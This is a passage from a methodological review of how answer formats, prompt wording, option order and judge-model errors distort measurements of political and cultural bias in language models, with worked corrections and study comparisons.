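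The chat logs contained too few real prompts to measure the model's stance, so the study can't show whether the generated prompts or the templates produce replies closer to those users receive. Three people ranked the generated prompts as about as realistic as real ones and more realistic than the templates, but prompts written to be even-handed may invite balanced replies more than real users' questions do. Either way, two free-text studies of the same model on the same topics can disagree about how far it leans.

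### Restricted and free answers in the same study

Two studies from 2026 each tested their models in both restricted and free-text formats. In *Framing the Narrative*, ten models answered questions on ten political topics both by choosing from five options and by writing freely, and three judge models scored the free text. The researchers varied the loaded terms in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", or the political assumptions behind it.

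In both formats, every model's answers moved towards the side that the wording favoured. The formats agreed less closely on a model's position. Across the seven open models, matched scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and were on the same side of the scale 70.6% of the time.

The effect of wording depended on the answer format. Loaded terms had a larger effect on restricted answers in nine of the ten models, while assumptions had a larger effect on free text in eight. Among the open models, changing the terms reversed the model's position in 24.0% of the restricted pairs and 9.8% of the free-text pairs.

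Some of these differences may have causes other than the format. In the assumption test, the restricted version asked models to rate their agreement with a statement, while the free-text version asked them a question that contained the assumption. The rate of free-text reversals also depended on the judge, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% across the three. But using a single judge changed the estimated effects of wording by an average of only 0.09 points on the five-point scale, so a judge can be good enough for one of a study's results but not for another.

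Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, measured authoritarian tendencies in 17 models in four ways. The models rated statements from 15 questionnaires on fixed scales, discussed the same statements in free text, chose among five possible actions in 120 short scenarios, and responded to 1,000 neutral requests from *IssueBench*. They often endorsed authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but did so much less in the realistic requests. Among the 14 finished models, the highest rate for realistic requests was 7.7%. (The other three were versions from earlier stages of one model's training.)

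A model's score on the fixed scales did not predict its behaviour on the realistic requests. The correlation across the 14 models was 0.01, compared with 0.65 for the free-text questionnaires and 0.56 for the scenarios. With so few models, free text and fixed scales might still predict equally well, since the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.91 for free text and from −0.47 to 0.61 for the fixed scales. The free-text prompts also told the models to reason step by step, while the fixed scales only let them choose an option, so some of free text's apparent advantage may come from the reasoning.

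The two studies do not contradict each other. In *Framing the Narrative*, the formats agreed best on how one model's answers change when the wording changes. Einwiller and colleagues looked at differences between models, which a format can measure wrongly even when it measures the effect of wording correctly.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model's mistakes change the percentages in a predictable way, so a researcher who knows its error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true share of replies that agree with a proposition. The judge catches a share *s* of these, and it correctly rejects a share *c* of the other replies. The share that it labels "agree" is

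observed = *s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the agreement it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the judge labels 40% of replies "agree", and that it correctly labels 90% of the replies that truly agree and 95% of those that don't. The corrected rate of agreement is (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 41%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of 1,000 replies, about 412 truly agree. The judge misses about 41 of these and wrongly labels about 29 others "agree", for a total of 400.

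The correction is large when the category is rare. If the same judge labels 8% of replies "agree", the corrected rate is 3.5%, because most of those labels are wrong. The correction also grows when the category is very common, because the judge then misses many more replies than it wrongly adds.

Scores from a weak judge need the largest corrections. For the free-text questionnaires, Einwiller and colleagues counted a reply as authoritarian only if all three of their judge models agreed. This rule caught 38% of the authoritarian replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. To correct for these errors, they subtract 3 percentage points from the measured share of authoritarian replies and divide the result by 0.35, the difference between the two rates, which nearly triples it.

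| Share that the judge labels | Corrected share, judge that catches 90% and rejects 95% | Corrected share, judge that catches 38% and rejects 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 49% |
| 40% | 41% | Impossible |
| 80% | 88% | Impossible |

The weaker judge would label only 38% of replies even if all of them belonged to the category, so its last two results are impossible. A corrected figure below 0% or above 100% means that the error rates are wrong for these replies or that the sample is skewed by chance.

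Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. Einwiller and colleagues estimate that 52.4% of Grok 4.1 Fast's free-text questionnaire replies were authoritarian, with a 95% interval from 34.4% to 100%. Their formula implies that the judges flagged about 21% of the replies.

The judge's error rates are estimated by comparing its labels with people's, so they are uncertain when the sample is small. If a judge correctly identifies 45 of the 50 replies that people labelled "agree", its true rate of doing so could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. In the example where the judge labelled 40% of replies "agree", that uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate between about 38% and 47%. A random sample contains few examples of a rare category, so Einwiller and colleagues had people label extra replies that the judges had flagged, then weighted the results to restore the true proportions.

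With three categories, such as "agree", "disagree" and "neither", how often a judge correctly rejects one category depends on the mix of the other two. For example, it may mistake a balanced reply for agreement more often than it mistakes disagreement for agreement. The researcher should then record how the judge labels replies that truly belong to each category and correct all three shares together.

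A judge may also classify one model's replies more accurately than another's. Suppose two models each agree 60% of the time, but the judge recognizes 90% of the agreeing replies from a blunt model and only 70% from one that hedges. If it correctly marks 95% of the other replies as not agreeing for both models, it records agreement rates of 56% and 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points between models that agree equally often. Applying the same correction to both models would not remove the difference, so the researcher has to estimate the judge's error rates for each model separately.

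In *Framing the Narrative*, any two of the judges put 70.2% to 78.1% of the open models' replies in the same category, but only 39.7% to 57.8% of the three commercial models' replies. In a human check of 200 replies, the human rating fell on the same side as the judges' median score 80.5% of the time. All 200 replies came from open models, so the check doesn't measure how accurate the judges were on the commercial ones.

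Agreement between judge models can't replace human labels, because the judges may share the same mistakes. Chalkidis's three judges agreed closely, but the study did not compare their labels with human ones. Anthropic reports that Claude and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar test, but this higher agreement doesn't show that the models were more accurate.

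The remaining disagreements can also be about what the category means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Llama 4. When one reply in a pair described the issue as complex but did not do what the user had asked, GPT-5 sometimes rated the pair as even-handed, while Claude rated it as uneven. No correction formula can settle this, because the researcher first has to decide whether a neutral but unhelpful reply counts as equal treatment.

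### Whether others can reproduce the result

Free text is realistic, but its results are harder to reproduce than those from a list of option letters. In *Framing the Narrative*, free-text scores varied more from run to run than restricted answers did, partly because the judges added variation. Anthropic warns that repeat runs of its test may give results somewhat outside the reported margins of error.

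However, a study of political leaning measures a rate over many replies, which can be stable even if no two texts match. In *IssueBench*, models of different sizes from the same family had almost identical distributions of stances. This would be very unlikely if chance differences between replies dominated the results.

If the replies are published, other researchers can also check the scoring without the original model. They can give the same texts to a new judge or to human readers, and apply a different definition of bias. They can't do this if the only reply on record is a letter such as "B". Chalkidis released the prompts, the replies and the judges' labels. If the judge is a model that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 70B, others can also repeat the original scoring after a company has withdrawn its own models.

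Collecting new replies is harder because companies update and retire their models, but restricted answers have the same problem. The larger disadvantage of free text is its cost. The reduced version of *IssueBench* has 636,000 prompts, so a judge must read 3.18 million texts per model if each prompt gets five replies. Researchers who can't afford this should cut the number of issues before the number of templates. A study of 20 issues with 1,000 templates each doesn't cover the other 192 issues, but its results for those 20 don't depend on a handful of wordings.

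## Testing how far the result depends on the format

A score from a single prompt doesn't show how much the score would change with another prompt. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the opening question of the Political Compass Test, scores moved by up to 2.5 points. To measure this variation, researchers can list the features of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, vary them together, and report the spread of the scores beside the average.

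Debevc and colleagues ran the PCT this way on eight open models, four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They drew 300 prompt configurations for each model and condition, and put all 62 propositions to the model with each one. They read the answers from the rescaled probabilities of the four options, so the study measures how stable forced answers are but can't show how often the models would have declined to answer.

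### Choosing what to vary

Debevc and colleagues varied these features in the basic condition.

| Feature of the prompt | Settings |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 languages |
| Text before the question | None, or one of five introductions |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 versions |
| Layout | Question first or options first |
| Answer keys | A–D, a–d, 1–4 or 0–3 |
| Order of labels and keys | 4 versions |

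In other conditions, the researchers also had the model answer as a political persona, such as a libertarian right-winger, and described the persona in ten different ways. They repeated everything at three levels of numerical precision, because people often run open models in compressed form.

A feature belongs on such a list only if changing it leaves the question the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this rule strictly, requiring all prompt variants to share the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. One introduction in the PCT study breaks the rule by telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers, this text raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on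 the four-step scale. It also moved the social score towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. These shifts are not measurement noise, because the instruction to accept the premise changes the task.

Earlier results help evaluators decide which features to test with the most runs. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the PCT to four small open models, using ten wordings of the prompt and two values for each of three text-generation settings. The wording significantly changed the economic score of all four models, but the social score of only one, Gemma. Temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, had no significant effect on any score. Neither did a limit on how many tokens the software considers at each step. The third setting, the number of candidate texts the software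 develops in parallel, had an effect for two models.

The null result for temperature is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested each setting separately without first removing the differences due to wording. Those differences make a small effect of temperature hard to detect.

They also trained the models further on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, the latter including film reviews and mathematics problems. Training on the neutral texts shifted the social score significantly in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and training on the political texts did so in 13 of 16. Any further training may alter how readily a model agrees or picks an extreme option, which the PCT would then score as a political shift. A researcher who compares two versions of a model should therefore test both under the full range of prompts before attributing a difference in their scores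 to politics.

Reordering the options had the largest reported effect, but part of it may come from how the answers were scored. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made seven kinds of change to factual and opinion questions and recorded how often a model kept its most common answer. For opinion questions, including the PCT, the rate was 93% after swapping words for near-synonyms, 89% after rewording the instruction, 77% after changing the option labels and 33% after reordering the options. Reordering also reduced the rate to 49% for factual questions, which is suspiciously low for models that can answer many of them correctly. The paper explains how the researchers matched substitute labels to the original options, but not how they matched reordered opinion options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose "agree" would have looked inconsistent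 because the letter for "agree" kept changing.

### Varying the features together

Changing one feature at a time and leaving the others at their usual setting is simpler, but the effect of one feature can depend on another. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had models predict which of two policy proposals particular people in Chile, France and Brazil had chosen. The prompt gave each person's position on a numeric left-right scale. In one test, the researchers added a note that the ends of the scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right".

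In France, the note raised agreement with people's real choices by 12.1 percentage points when the proposals were in their original order, but lowered it by 6.0 points when the researchers swapped them. The French data always listed the chosen proposal first, so any bias towards the first position would raise agreement in the original order. Averaged over both orders, the gain was only about 3 points, a quarter of what a test in the original order alone would have shown.

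Testing every combination is rarely possible. The six features in the table allow 13,440 combinations, and the persona descriptions raise this to 134,400. Debevc and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers every setting of every feature in far fewer runs. For a list of settings like theirs, it works roughly as follows.

1. For each feature, write a list of 300 entries in which every setting appears in its planned proportion.
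2. Shuffle each list separately.
3. Combine the first entry of every list into the first configuration, the second entries into the second, and so on.

Each language then appears in about 21 configurations and each order of labels and keys in about 75. Simple random sampling could have used one language 12 times and another 30 times. The sample is large enough to estimate the average effect of each feature but too small for most questions about pairs of features, because each language appears with each order only about five times.

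A smaller study can vary fewer features and test every combination. Four orders and five wordings make 20 prompts per proposition, or 1,240 replies per model for the whole PCT.

### Reversing the labels and the keys

Debevc and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the options with four versions of the list.

| Version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Strongly disagree | B. Disagree | C. Agree | D. Strongly agree |
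| Labels reversed | A. Strongly agree | B. Agree | C. Disagree | D. Strongly disagree |
| Keys reversed | D. Strongly disagree | C. Disagree | B. Agree | A. Strongly agree |
| Both reversed | D. Strongly agree | C. Agree | B. Disagree | A. Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first line strongly disagrees in two versions and strongly agrees in the other two. The same is true of a model that always picks the letter A, but the pairs of versions are different. Reversing only the labels would also have cancelled out both habits, but it would not have shown which one a model had, because A is the first line in both of those versions.

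Without this correction, a model that always picks the first option scores about (0, +4.36), which is near the middle of the economic axis and well into the authoritarian half of the social one. The axes differ because of how the PCT's propositions are worded. Agreement moves the economic score to the right on nine propositions and to the left on nine, so identical answers cancel. Agreement moves the social score one way on 31 propositions and the other way on 12, which leaves 19 that don't cancel. Going from one extreme option to the other on a social proposition changes the score by 0.47 points on average, so an extreme answer moves it about 0.235 from the middle. Over 19 propositions, that adds up to about 4.5, close to the reported 4.36.

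The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Debevc and colleagues give "strongly disagree" as the first option, which would mean that always disagreeing produces an authoritarian score. But their introduction about accepting premises made models agree more with several propositions and moved them towards the authoritarian end. Anyone reusing the figure should check its sign on the test's website. The correction works either way, because the two extreme answers shift the score in opposite directions.

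Other studies have found order effects of different sizes. Swapping the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices in Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's main comparisons. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers reversed it for half of the replies. Einwiller and colleagues found an average change of only 0.03 in their study of authoritarian attitudes, for both fixed-scale and free-text answers. But that figure is an average over models, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. It is hard to predict whether order matters for a particular model, but it is easy to test.

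### Testing statements with the opposite meaning

Detecting a model that agrees with everything requires also giving it a statement with the opposite meaning, as with yes/no questions. Reversing the options or rewording the original statement will not reveal the problem.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. For each statement, they made three paraphrases, a version with "not" and a version that reversed the meaning without "not". They also swapped the order of the two answers, used six wordings of the instruction and collected 30 replies to every prompt.

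A model passed the test for a statement only if it gave the same answer when the statement was paraphrased or the answer options were swapped, and the opposite answer to the two reversed versions. Its 30 replies also had to lean clearly to one side, with a 95% interval for the share of favourable replies that excluded both 45% and 55%.

Paraphrases were an easier test than negations. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 between originals and paraphrases, and six students who answered a sample of 50 statements scored 0.90. When statements were negated with "not", a perfect score would be −1, because every answer should reverse. The students scored −0.69 and Llama only −0.36. The students' score is a useful limit on what to expect, because negated policy statements also confuse people, and requiring perfect reversal would exclude many sincere human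 answers.

Ceron and colleagues then scored only the statements on which a model had passed every test. The larger models still sided more with left-wing parties, but they also favoured law-and-order policies and had no consistent position on migration. Filtering made the results vary less between instructions for every model except GPT-3.5. The tests compared answers only within each instruction, so the reduced variation between instructions is evidence that the filter helps.

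But the filter also changes what the score describes, because it keeps only the statements that the model answers consistently. Most models mainly agreed with those statements. For the two smallest models, too few statements were left to describe their views on most policy issues. As with non-answers, the researcher should report how many statements were removed and which ones, and calculate the result with and without them.

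### Splitting the spread into two parts

Scores vary for two reasons. A model may be undecided, so that it answers the same prompt differently each time, or its answers may depend on the prompt. Debevc and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula. If *C* is the score and *s* is a prompt configuration, then

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

The first term is the variance of the score under a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts. It measures the model's own uncertainty. The second is the variance of the average score across prompts, which measures sensitivity to the prompt.

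Suppose that half of the prompts give an average economic score of −1 and the other half give −3, and that the variance from run to run is 4 under every prompt. The first term, the variance between runs, is 4, and the second, the variance between prompts, is 1, for a total of 5. Running one prompt 100 times reduces the standard error from run-to-run variation to 0.2 points, but the result will be close to −1 or −3, depending on the prompt, and not to −2, the average over all the prompts. Estimating that average requires more prompts.

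The first term can be large. In the researchers' reconstruction of the scoring, a model that picks options at random has a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social one. Such a model would score more than two points from the economic centre in about 30% of runs, and a researcher who ran the test only once could easily mistake it for moderately left-wing or right-wing.

Debevc and colleagues calculated this term from the probabilities of the four options, so they did not need repeated runs to estimate it. They then divided the second term among the features of the prompt, with a remainder for what the features did not explain. Language was among the most influential features, often moving scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Numerical precision mattered least in the larger models. Nearly every feature had a statistically significant effect in the seven models above one billion parameters,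 but with 5,400 configurations per model even trivial effects are significant, so the figure to report is the size of the effect in points.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always gives its most probable answer, moves uncertainty from the first term to the second. Suppose a model agrees with a probability of 55% under one wording and 45% under another. At ordinary settings, its answers vary from run to run, and its average rate of agreement differs by only 10 percentage points between the wordings. At a temperature of zero, it always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second. When Debevc and colleagues changed the temperature, the total spread in the larger models stayed roughly the same, but the balance between the two terms shifted. A researcher who runs one prompt at zero temperature will therefore get the same answer every time and may wrongly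 conclude that the model strongly favours that answer.

*Hidden Measurement Error* recommends averaging results over interchangeable features of a test, such as equivalent wordings, and reporting them separately for deliberate choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method. The answer format is one of these deliberate choices. If a model scores −3 with forced options and 0 in free text, the average of −1.5 doesn't describe how it answers in either format.

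A report should give both the spread of scores between prompts and the margin of error for their average. If a model has an average economic score of −2.0 over 300 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between prompts, the margin of error is only about 0.1, so the study has measured the average over these prompts very precisely. But another researcher who used just one of the prompts could easily get anything from −4 to 0, and readers couldn't tell this from "−2.0 ± 0.1" alone.

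To compare two models, the researcher should run both on the same configurations and average the differences. If a wording moves both models to the left, the difference between them changes little. For surveys of simulated people, *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a significance test designed to remain valid across equivalent wordings.

### When a corrected score is near the centre

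Random answers average out at the centre of the compass. With counterbalancing, the answers of a model that chooses options by their position or label also average out there. A corrected score near (0, 0) may therefore come from moderate views or from answers that have nothing to do with the propositions.

To distinguish these cases, Debevc and colleagues took the model's most probable option for each proposition and recorded whether it was one of the two extremes and whether it pointed towards the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models. Random answers would point that way half the time. On the social axis, a model that always gave the same answer could have reached 72%, because that answer points towards the libertarian side on 31 of the 43 propositions. The researchers therefore averaged those 31 and the other 12 separately and gave the two averages equal weight,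 which brings such a model back to 50%.

The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre even though its answers were not moderate. It chose an extreme option for 79% of the economic propositions, but exactly half of its answers pointed left, so strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out. The largest Gemma model pointed left on 71% of the economic propositions. When it was told to answer as a centrist, its share of extreme answers fell from 61% to 21%, but it still pointed left on 64% of the propositions. Moderation should appear on this test as mild answers with a consistent direction.

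Another check is to assign the model a persona in the prompt. The second-largest Gemma had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist, so its answers clearly depended on the propositions. If a model stays near the centre whatever the persona, its central score is poor evidence of moderate views.

The same problem affects studies of which social group a model resembles. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on matters such as sex, health insurance and income, to 43 models. With the options in their original order, the models tended to favour the one labelled A. The researchers then averaged the answers over all orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders for the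 longest lists. After this, base models of every size gave almost equal probability to every option on every question.

Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the American population. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

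If a model gives 50% to each answer on every yes/no question, it will seem to represent a group in which 55% say yes better than one in which 90% do, whatever the question is about. This can be mistaken for a political finding. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in opinion polls, including those behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. Within the categories of ideology, income and religion, these were the groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

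Census questions are an odd choice for a model, which has no sex or health insurance, so an even split may be the most sensible reply to some of them. The tested models are also old, and the larger Gemma and Qwen models still leaned clearly on the PCT after correction. Even so, before reporting that a model resembles some group, researchers should check whether a made-up respondent who picks options at random resembles that group just as much.

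### Letting the model write before it chooses

All the scores so far come from models that had to choose an option immediately. Debevc and colleagues also ran an English-only version in which the model first answered the proposition in its own words, so it could explain or qualify its view before choosing. They then added a phrase such as "Final answer key:" and read the probabilities of the four options. The propositions and the scoring stayed the same.

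| Change from immediate choice | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Text first, without hidden reasoning | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Text first, with hidden reasoning | −1.91 | −1.54 |

Both versions moved scores towards the libertarian left. The shifts in the first row are only suggestive, because their intervals include zero once the analysis accounts for dependence between results from the same model. The shifts with reasoning are larger and clearer, but only 12 configurations per model matched exactly between the two designs, so even these estimates come from a small part of the data.

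The rows differ by 1.26 points on the economic axis, but this doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, because the first row includes Gemma and only the Qwen models have a reasoning mode. A direct comparison of Qwen with and without reasoning, which had many more matching configurations, showed a shift of only −0.33 on the economic axis and −0.20 on the social axis, where the interval included zero. The two modes also ran at different temperatures, so reasoning may not explain even these small changes.

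With reasoning, the typical spread on the social axis also fell by 44%. The average moved too, so the smaller spread does not show that the same position is being measured more precisely.

When the text took an explicit position and the final choice was clear, the two matched 95.0% of the time. The rate was 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model, so part of any shift in its score could come from misclassifying its own text. The final step also allowed only the four PCT options, so even a balanced essay became agreement or disagreement. The results therefore show the effect of writing before a forced choice, and removing the choice could have a larger effect.

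A researcher who wants to compare formats should fix the matching configurations in advance, for example by drawing 100 and running every format on all of them at the same temperature. Generating text takes far more computing than reading probabilities. The text-first runs used about 672 hours of processor time for one language and one level of precision, while the immediate choices used about 40 hours for 14 languages and three levels.

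### Steadying the answers with human data

Researchers can also try to reduce the instability. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues tried this by showing the model 60 policy questions with the yes/no answers of a member of the Swiss parliament, then asking it a question about values, such as whether innocent people have anything to fear from state security measures. They repeated this for up to 192 members and defined bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who had said yes.

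To test stability, they wrote 50 paraphrases of each of the seven target questions. Adding the examples reduced the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 405B's bias score across paraphrases from 30.1 to 11.5 percentage points. The standard deviation fell less for the two smaller Llama models and least for GPT-3.5, from 25.2 to 21.7.

Much of the improvement did not depend on the members' real answers. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the standard deviation for Llama 3.1 8B was 16.5, almost the same as the 16.2 with real answers. Sixty examples, whether their answers are real or random, lead the model to reply "yes" or "no", and this alone makes its replies steadier. Real answers helped the 405B model more, since random ones reduced its standard deviation only to 19.9.

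Random and real answers gave similar stability but different bias scores. In some cases the direction of the bias reversed, as it did for the 405B model on a question about the free market. The order of the examples also mattered, and the last one had a strong influence. The method therefore makes the result less sensitive to the wording of the question but also makes it depend on the examples, whose effect the researcher then has to test.

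Including example answers in the prompt also changes what the study measures. A model that continues a politician's questionnaire is predicting that politician's next answer, so a bias score near zero means that its errors balance out, not that it would be neutral if a user asked for its view. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that low bias with the examples doesn't rule out bias without them. The approach suits studies that simulate people and allows comparisons with base models, which rarely reply "yes" or "no" without examples.

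The base version of OLMo, a small open model, had the steadiest bias score in the comparison, varying by only 1.9 points across paraphrases, but it had answered "no" to every question for every politician.

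## Comparing studies that used different formats

Two papers can test the same model in different answer formats and reach opposite conclusions. Whether the conclusions really conflict depends on which part of the results each one is based on.

### Score, sign, ranking and item pattern

Changing the format can affect a model's score, the sign of that score, the ranking of models, and the item pattern (which propositions a model accepts and which it rejects).

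| Part of the result | A conclusion that needs it | How to check it across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The model is as far left as the average Democrat | Difference in points |
| Sign | The model leans left | Whether both scores fall clearly on the same side of the midpoint |
| Ranking | One model leans further left than another | Rank correlation, or the pairs of models that swap places |
| Item pattern | The model supports redistribution but opposes immigration | Correlation across items, or the share of items with the same answer |

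Each of these can stay the same across formats while the others change. Suppose a model accepts two propositions and rejects two in one format, then reverses all four answers in another. If accepting counts +1 and rejecting −1, the score is 0 both times. A format that lowers the score on every item by the same amount preserves the item pattern, so the correlation is 1, but the sign can still change.

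"Consistent across formats" can therefore mean several things. Scores from two formats can be highly correlated but differ greatly in size, and two formats can produce the same average score even when the individual answers are unrelated.

### A reversed ranking

Merzlyakova and colleagues put the same questions to three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) as multiple choice, as ratings and as open questions. One set of 360 questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias built on very short stories. For half of the questions, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is that nobody can tell. For example, Sandra and David both work in the biology building, and the question is which of them is the scientist. The bias score runs from −100 (always against the stereotype) to +100 (always in line with it), and a reply that names nobody counts as zero.

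The other set was 158 OpinionQA questions about gender. For these, the researchers measured how far each model's answers were from those of the American public, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Model | Multiple choice | Ratings | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score, unclear stories | Mistral | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| | Llama | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| | Gemma | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 |
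| Distance from the public | Mistral | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.379 |
| | Llama | 0.317 | 0.171 | 0.373 |
| | Gemma | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.409 |

Mistral was the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, while the opposite was true of Gemma. The whole order also reversed on the opinion questions, where Mistral's answers were closest to the public's in multiple choice and Gemma's were closest on ratings.

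With only three models, two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in six, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. The size of the changes is better evidence, since Mistral's bias score fell by 15 points between multiple choice and free text, while Gemma's fell by less than 2.

The published figures also show where Mistral's fall came from. The bias score for unclear stories is the share of replies that name someone, multiplied by how strongly those replies favour the stereotype. Dividing the score by that share therefore gives the strength of the preference for the stereotype.

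| Model | Named someone, multiple choice | Stereotyped share of those | Named someone, free text | Stereotyped share of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 36.5% | 72% | 2.5% | 78% |
| Llama | 49.9% | 66% | 19.2% | 71% |
| Gemma | 21.0% | 76% | 33.7% | 64% |

Mistral looked unbiased in free text because it had almost stopped guessing. When it did name someone, it followed the stereotype at least as often as in the restricted format, although this figure comes from only about 90 replies. The free-text score is therefore a fair measure of how often users will meet a stereotype, but both formats give the same result about which way the model guesses.

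Gemma guessed more often in free text than in multiple choice, but mainly when the prompt told it not to explain itself. Under that instruction it recognised 54.9% of the unclear stories as unclear, compared with 77.7% when it had to explain its reasoning and 79.0% in multiple choice. Part of the apparent effect of free text on Gemma therefore comes from the instruction.

In part of Merzlyakova and colleagues' data, reordering the options changed the score more than changing the format did, although they describe the reversal as the larger effect. On questions that used labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's multiple-choice score ranged from +7.4 to +30.7 depending on the order, while its average fell by 16.5 points between multiple choice and free text. A study that used a single order could have found a much smaller or much larger effect of format than this one did.

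The ratings are the hardest of the three to compare, because they changed the task. The model rated its agreement with a statement about either Sandra or David, rather than choosing between them, so it could agree that both were the scientist. For the opinion questions, the researchers turned a model's ratings of all the options into a distribution by rescaling them to add up to 100%. This alone can bring a model's distribution closer to the public's. Suppose the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 between four options, and a model always chooses the first. 60% of its answers would have to change to match the public's. If the same model rates the four options 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, rescaling gives 50, 30, 20 and 0, and only 10% would have to change. Merzlyakova and colleagues accept that the smaller distances for ratings partly reflect this calculation.

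### Closer to people or further away

Studies of cultural alignment measure how well a model's answers match those of people in a particular country. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) counts more than 20 such studies from 2023 and 2024 that relied on multiple choice. It tests four response formats, using the World Values Survey and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism. The model had to choose an option, choose from the same options in reverse order, answer an open question with instructions to take a position, or answer without any constraint. Alignment was stronger in the less restricted formats, and reordering the options made the answers inconsistent.

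In Merzlyakova's opinion results, by contrast, all three models' answers were further from the public's in free text than in multiple choice. One possible reason is that the judge model recorded refusals, and replies that matched no option, as "Refused", an answer that few people give in surveys. But half of the distance measure excludes "Refused", and that half also rose for every model, for example from 0.203 to 0.249 for Mistral, so something else must contribute.

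The studies used different questions, models and human comparison groups, so they don't contradict each other outright. Together they rule out the general claim that free text brings models closer to people, and the general claim that it moves them further away. Both claims are about scores, which are the part of a result most sensitive to format.

Khan and colleagues found that reversing a scale could move a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also tested cultural preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Five models then judged 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The researchers varied whether the models compared the two letters or rated them separately, whether the models gave reasons first, how many points the scale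 had, and whether the model played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach.

The effects differed greatly between dimensions. Preferences were scored from −1 to +1. Asking for reasons had an effect size of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term thinking, but its effect on the preference about hierarchy was 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing the number of points had effects between 0.03 and 0.09. Any correction for converting results from one format to another would therefore have to differ for each topic.

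Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, or 1.9 times with prompts tuned on real survey data. Some of this gap is expected, because a country's result averages many people's answers and so lies nearer the middle of the scale than almost any one person's. A real person's answers would also be further from the national averages than those averages are from each other. Still, if a model is far from every country, small differences may determine which country it is closest to, and a new format can reverse them.

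### Rankings that held

There is also evidence of stability across formats. According to the literature review in *GYROval*, Moore and colleagues (2024) found consistency between multiple-choice and open-ended answers. This is compatible with Merzlyakova's finding, because a model can be consistent across the two formats and still change places with a similar model.

*GYROval* reports that the order of 20 models persisted while their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. The benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. The choice is between obedient and emancipative values on one axis, and between sacred and secular values on the other. The score is the share of emancipative or secular choices. Models made such choices 57.3% of the time when they acted as an agent for someone and 79.7% when they judged another person's behaviour. Across topics,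 the share ranged from 54.9% for science to 75.6% for family.

However, the rankings differed considerably. The average rank correlations between conditions are below, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| What changed | Obedient or emancipative | Sacred or secular |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role (four roles) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The topic (seven topics) | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| English or Russian (11 models) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
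| Temperature (11 models) | 0.97 | 0.99 |

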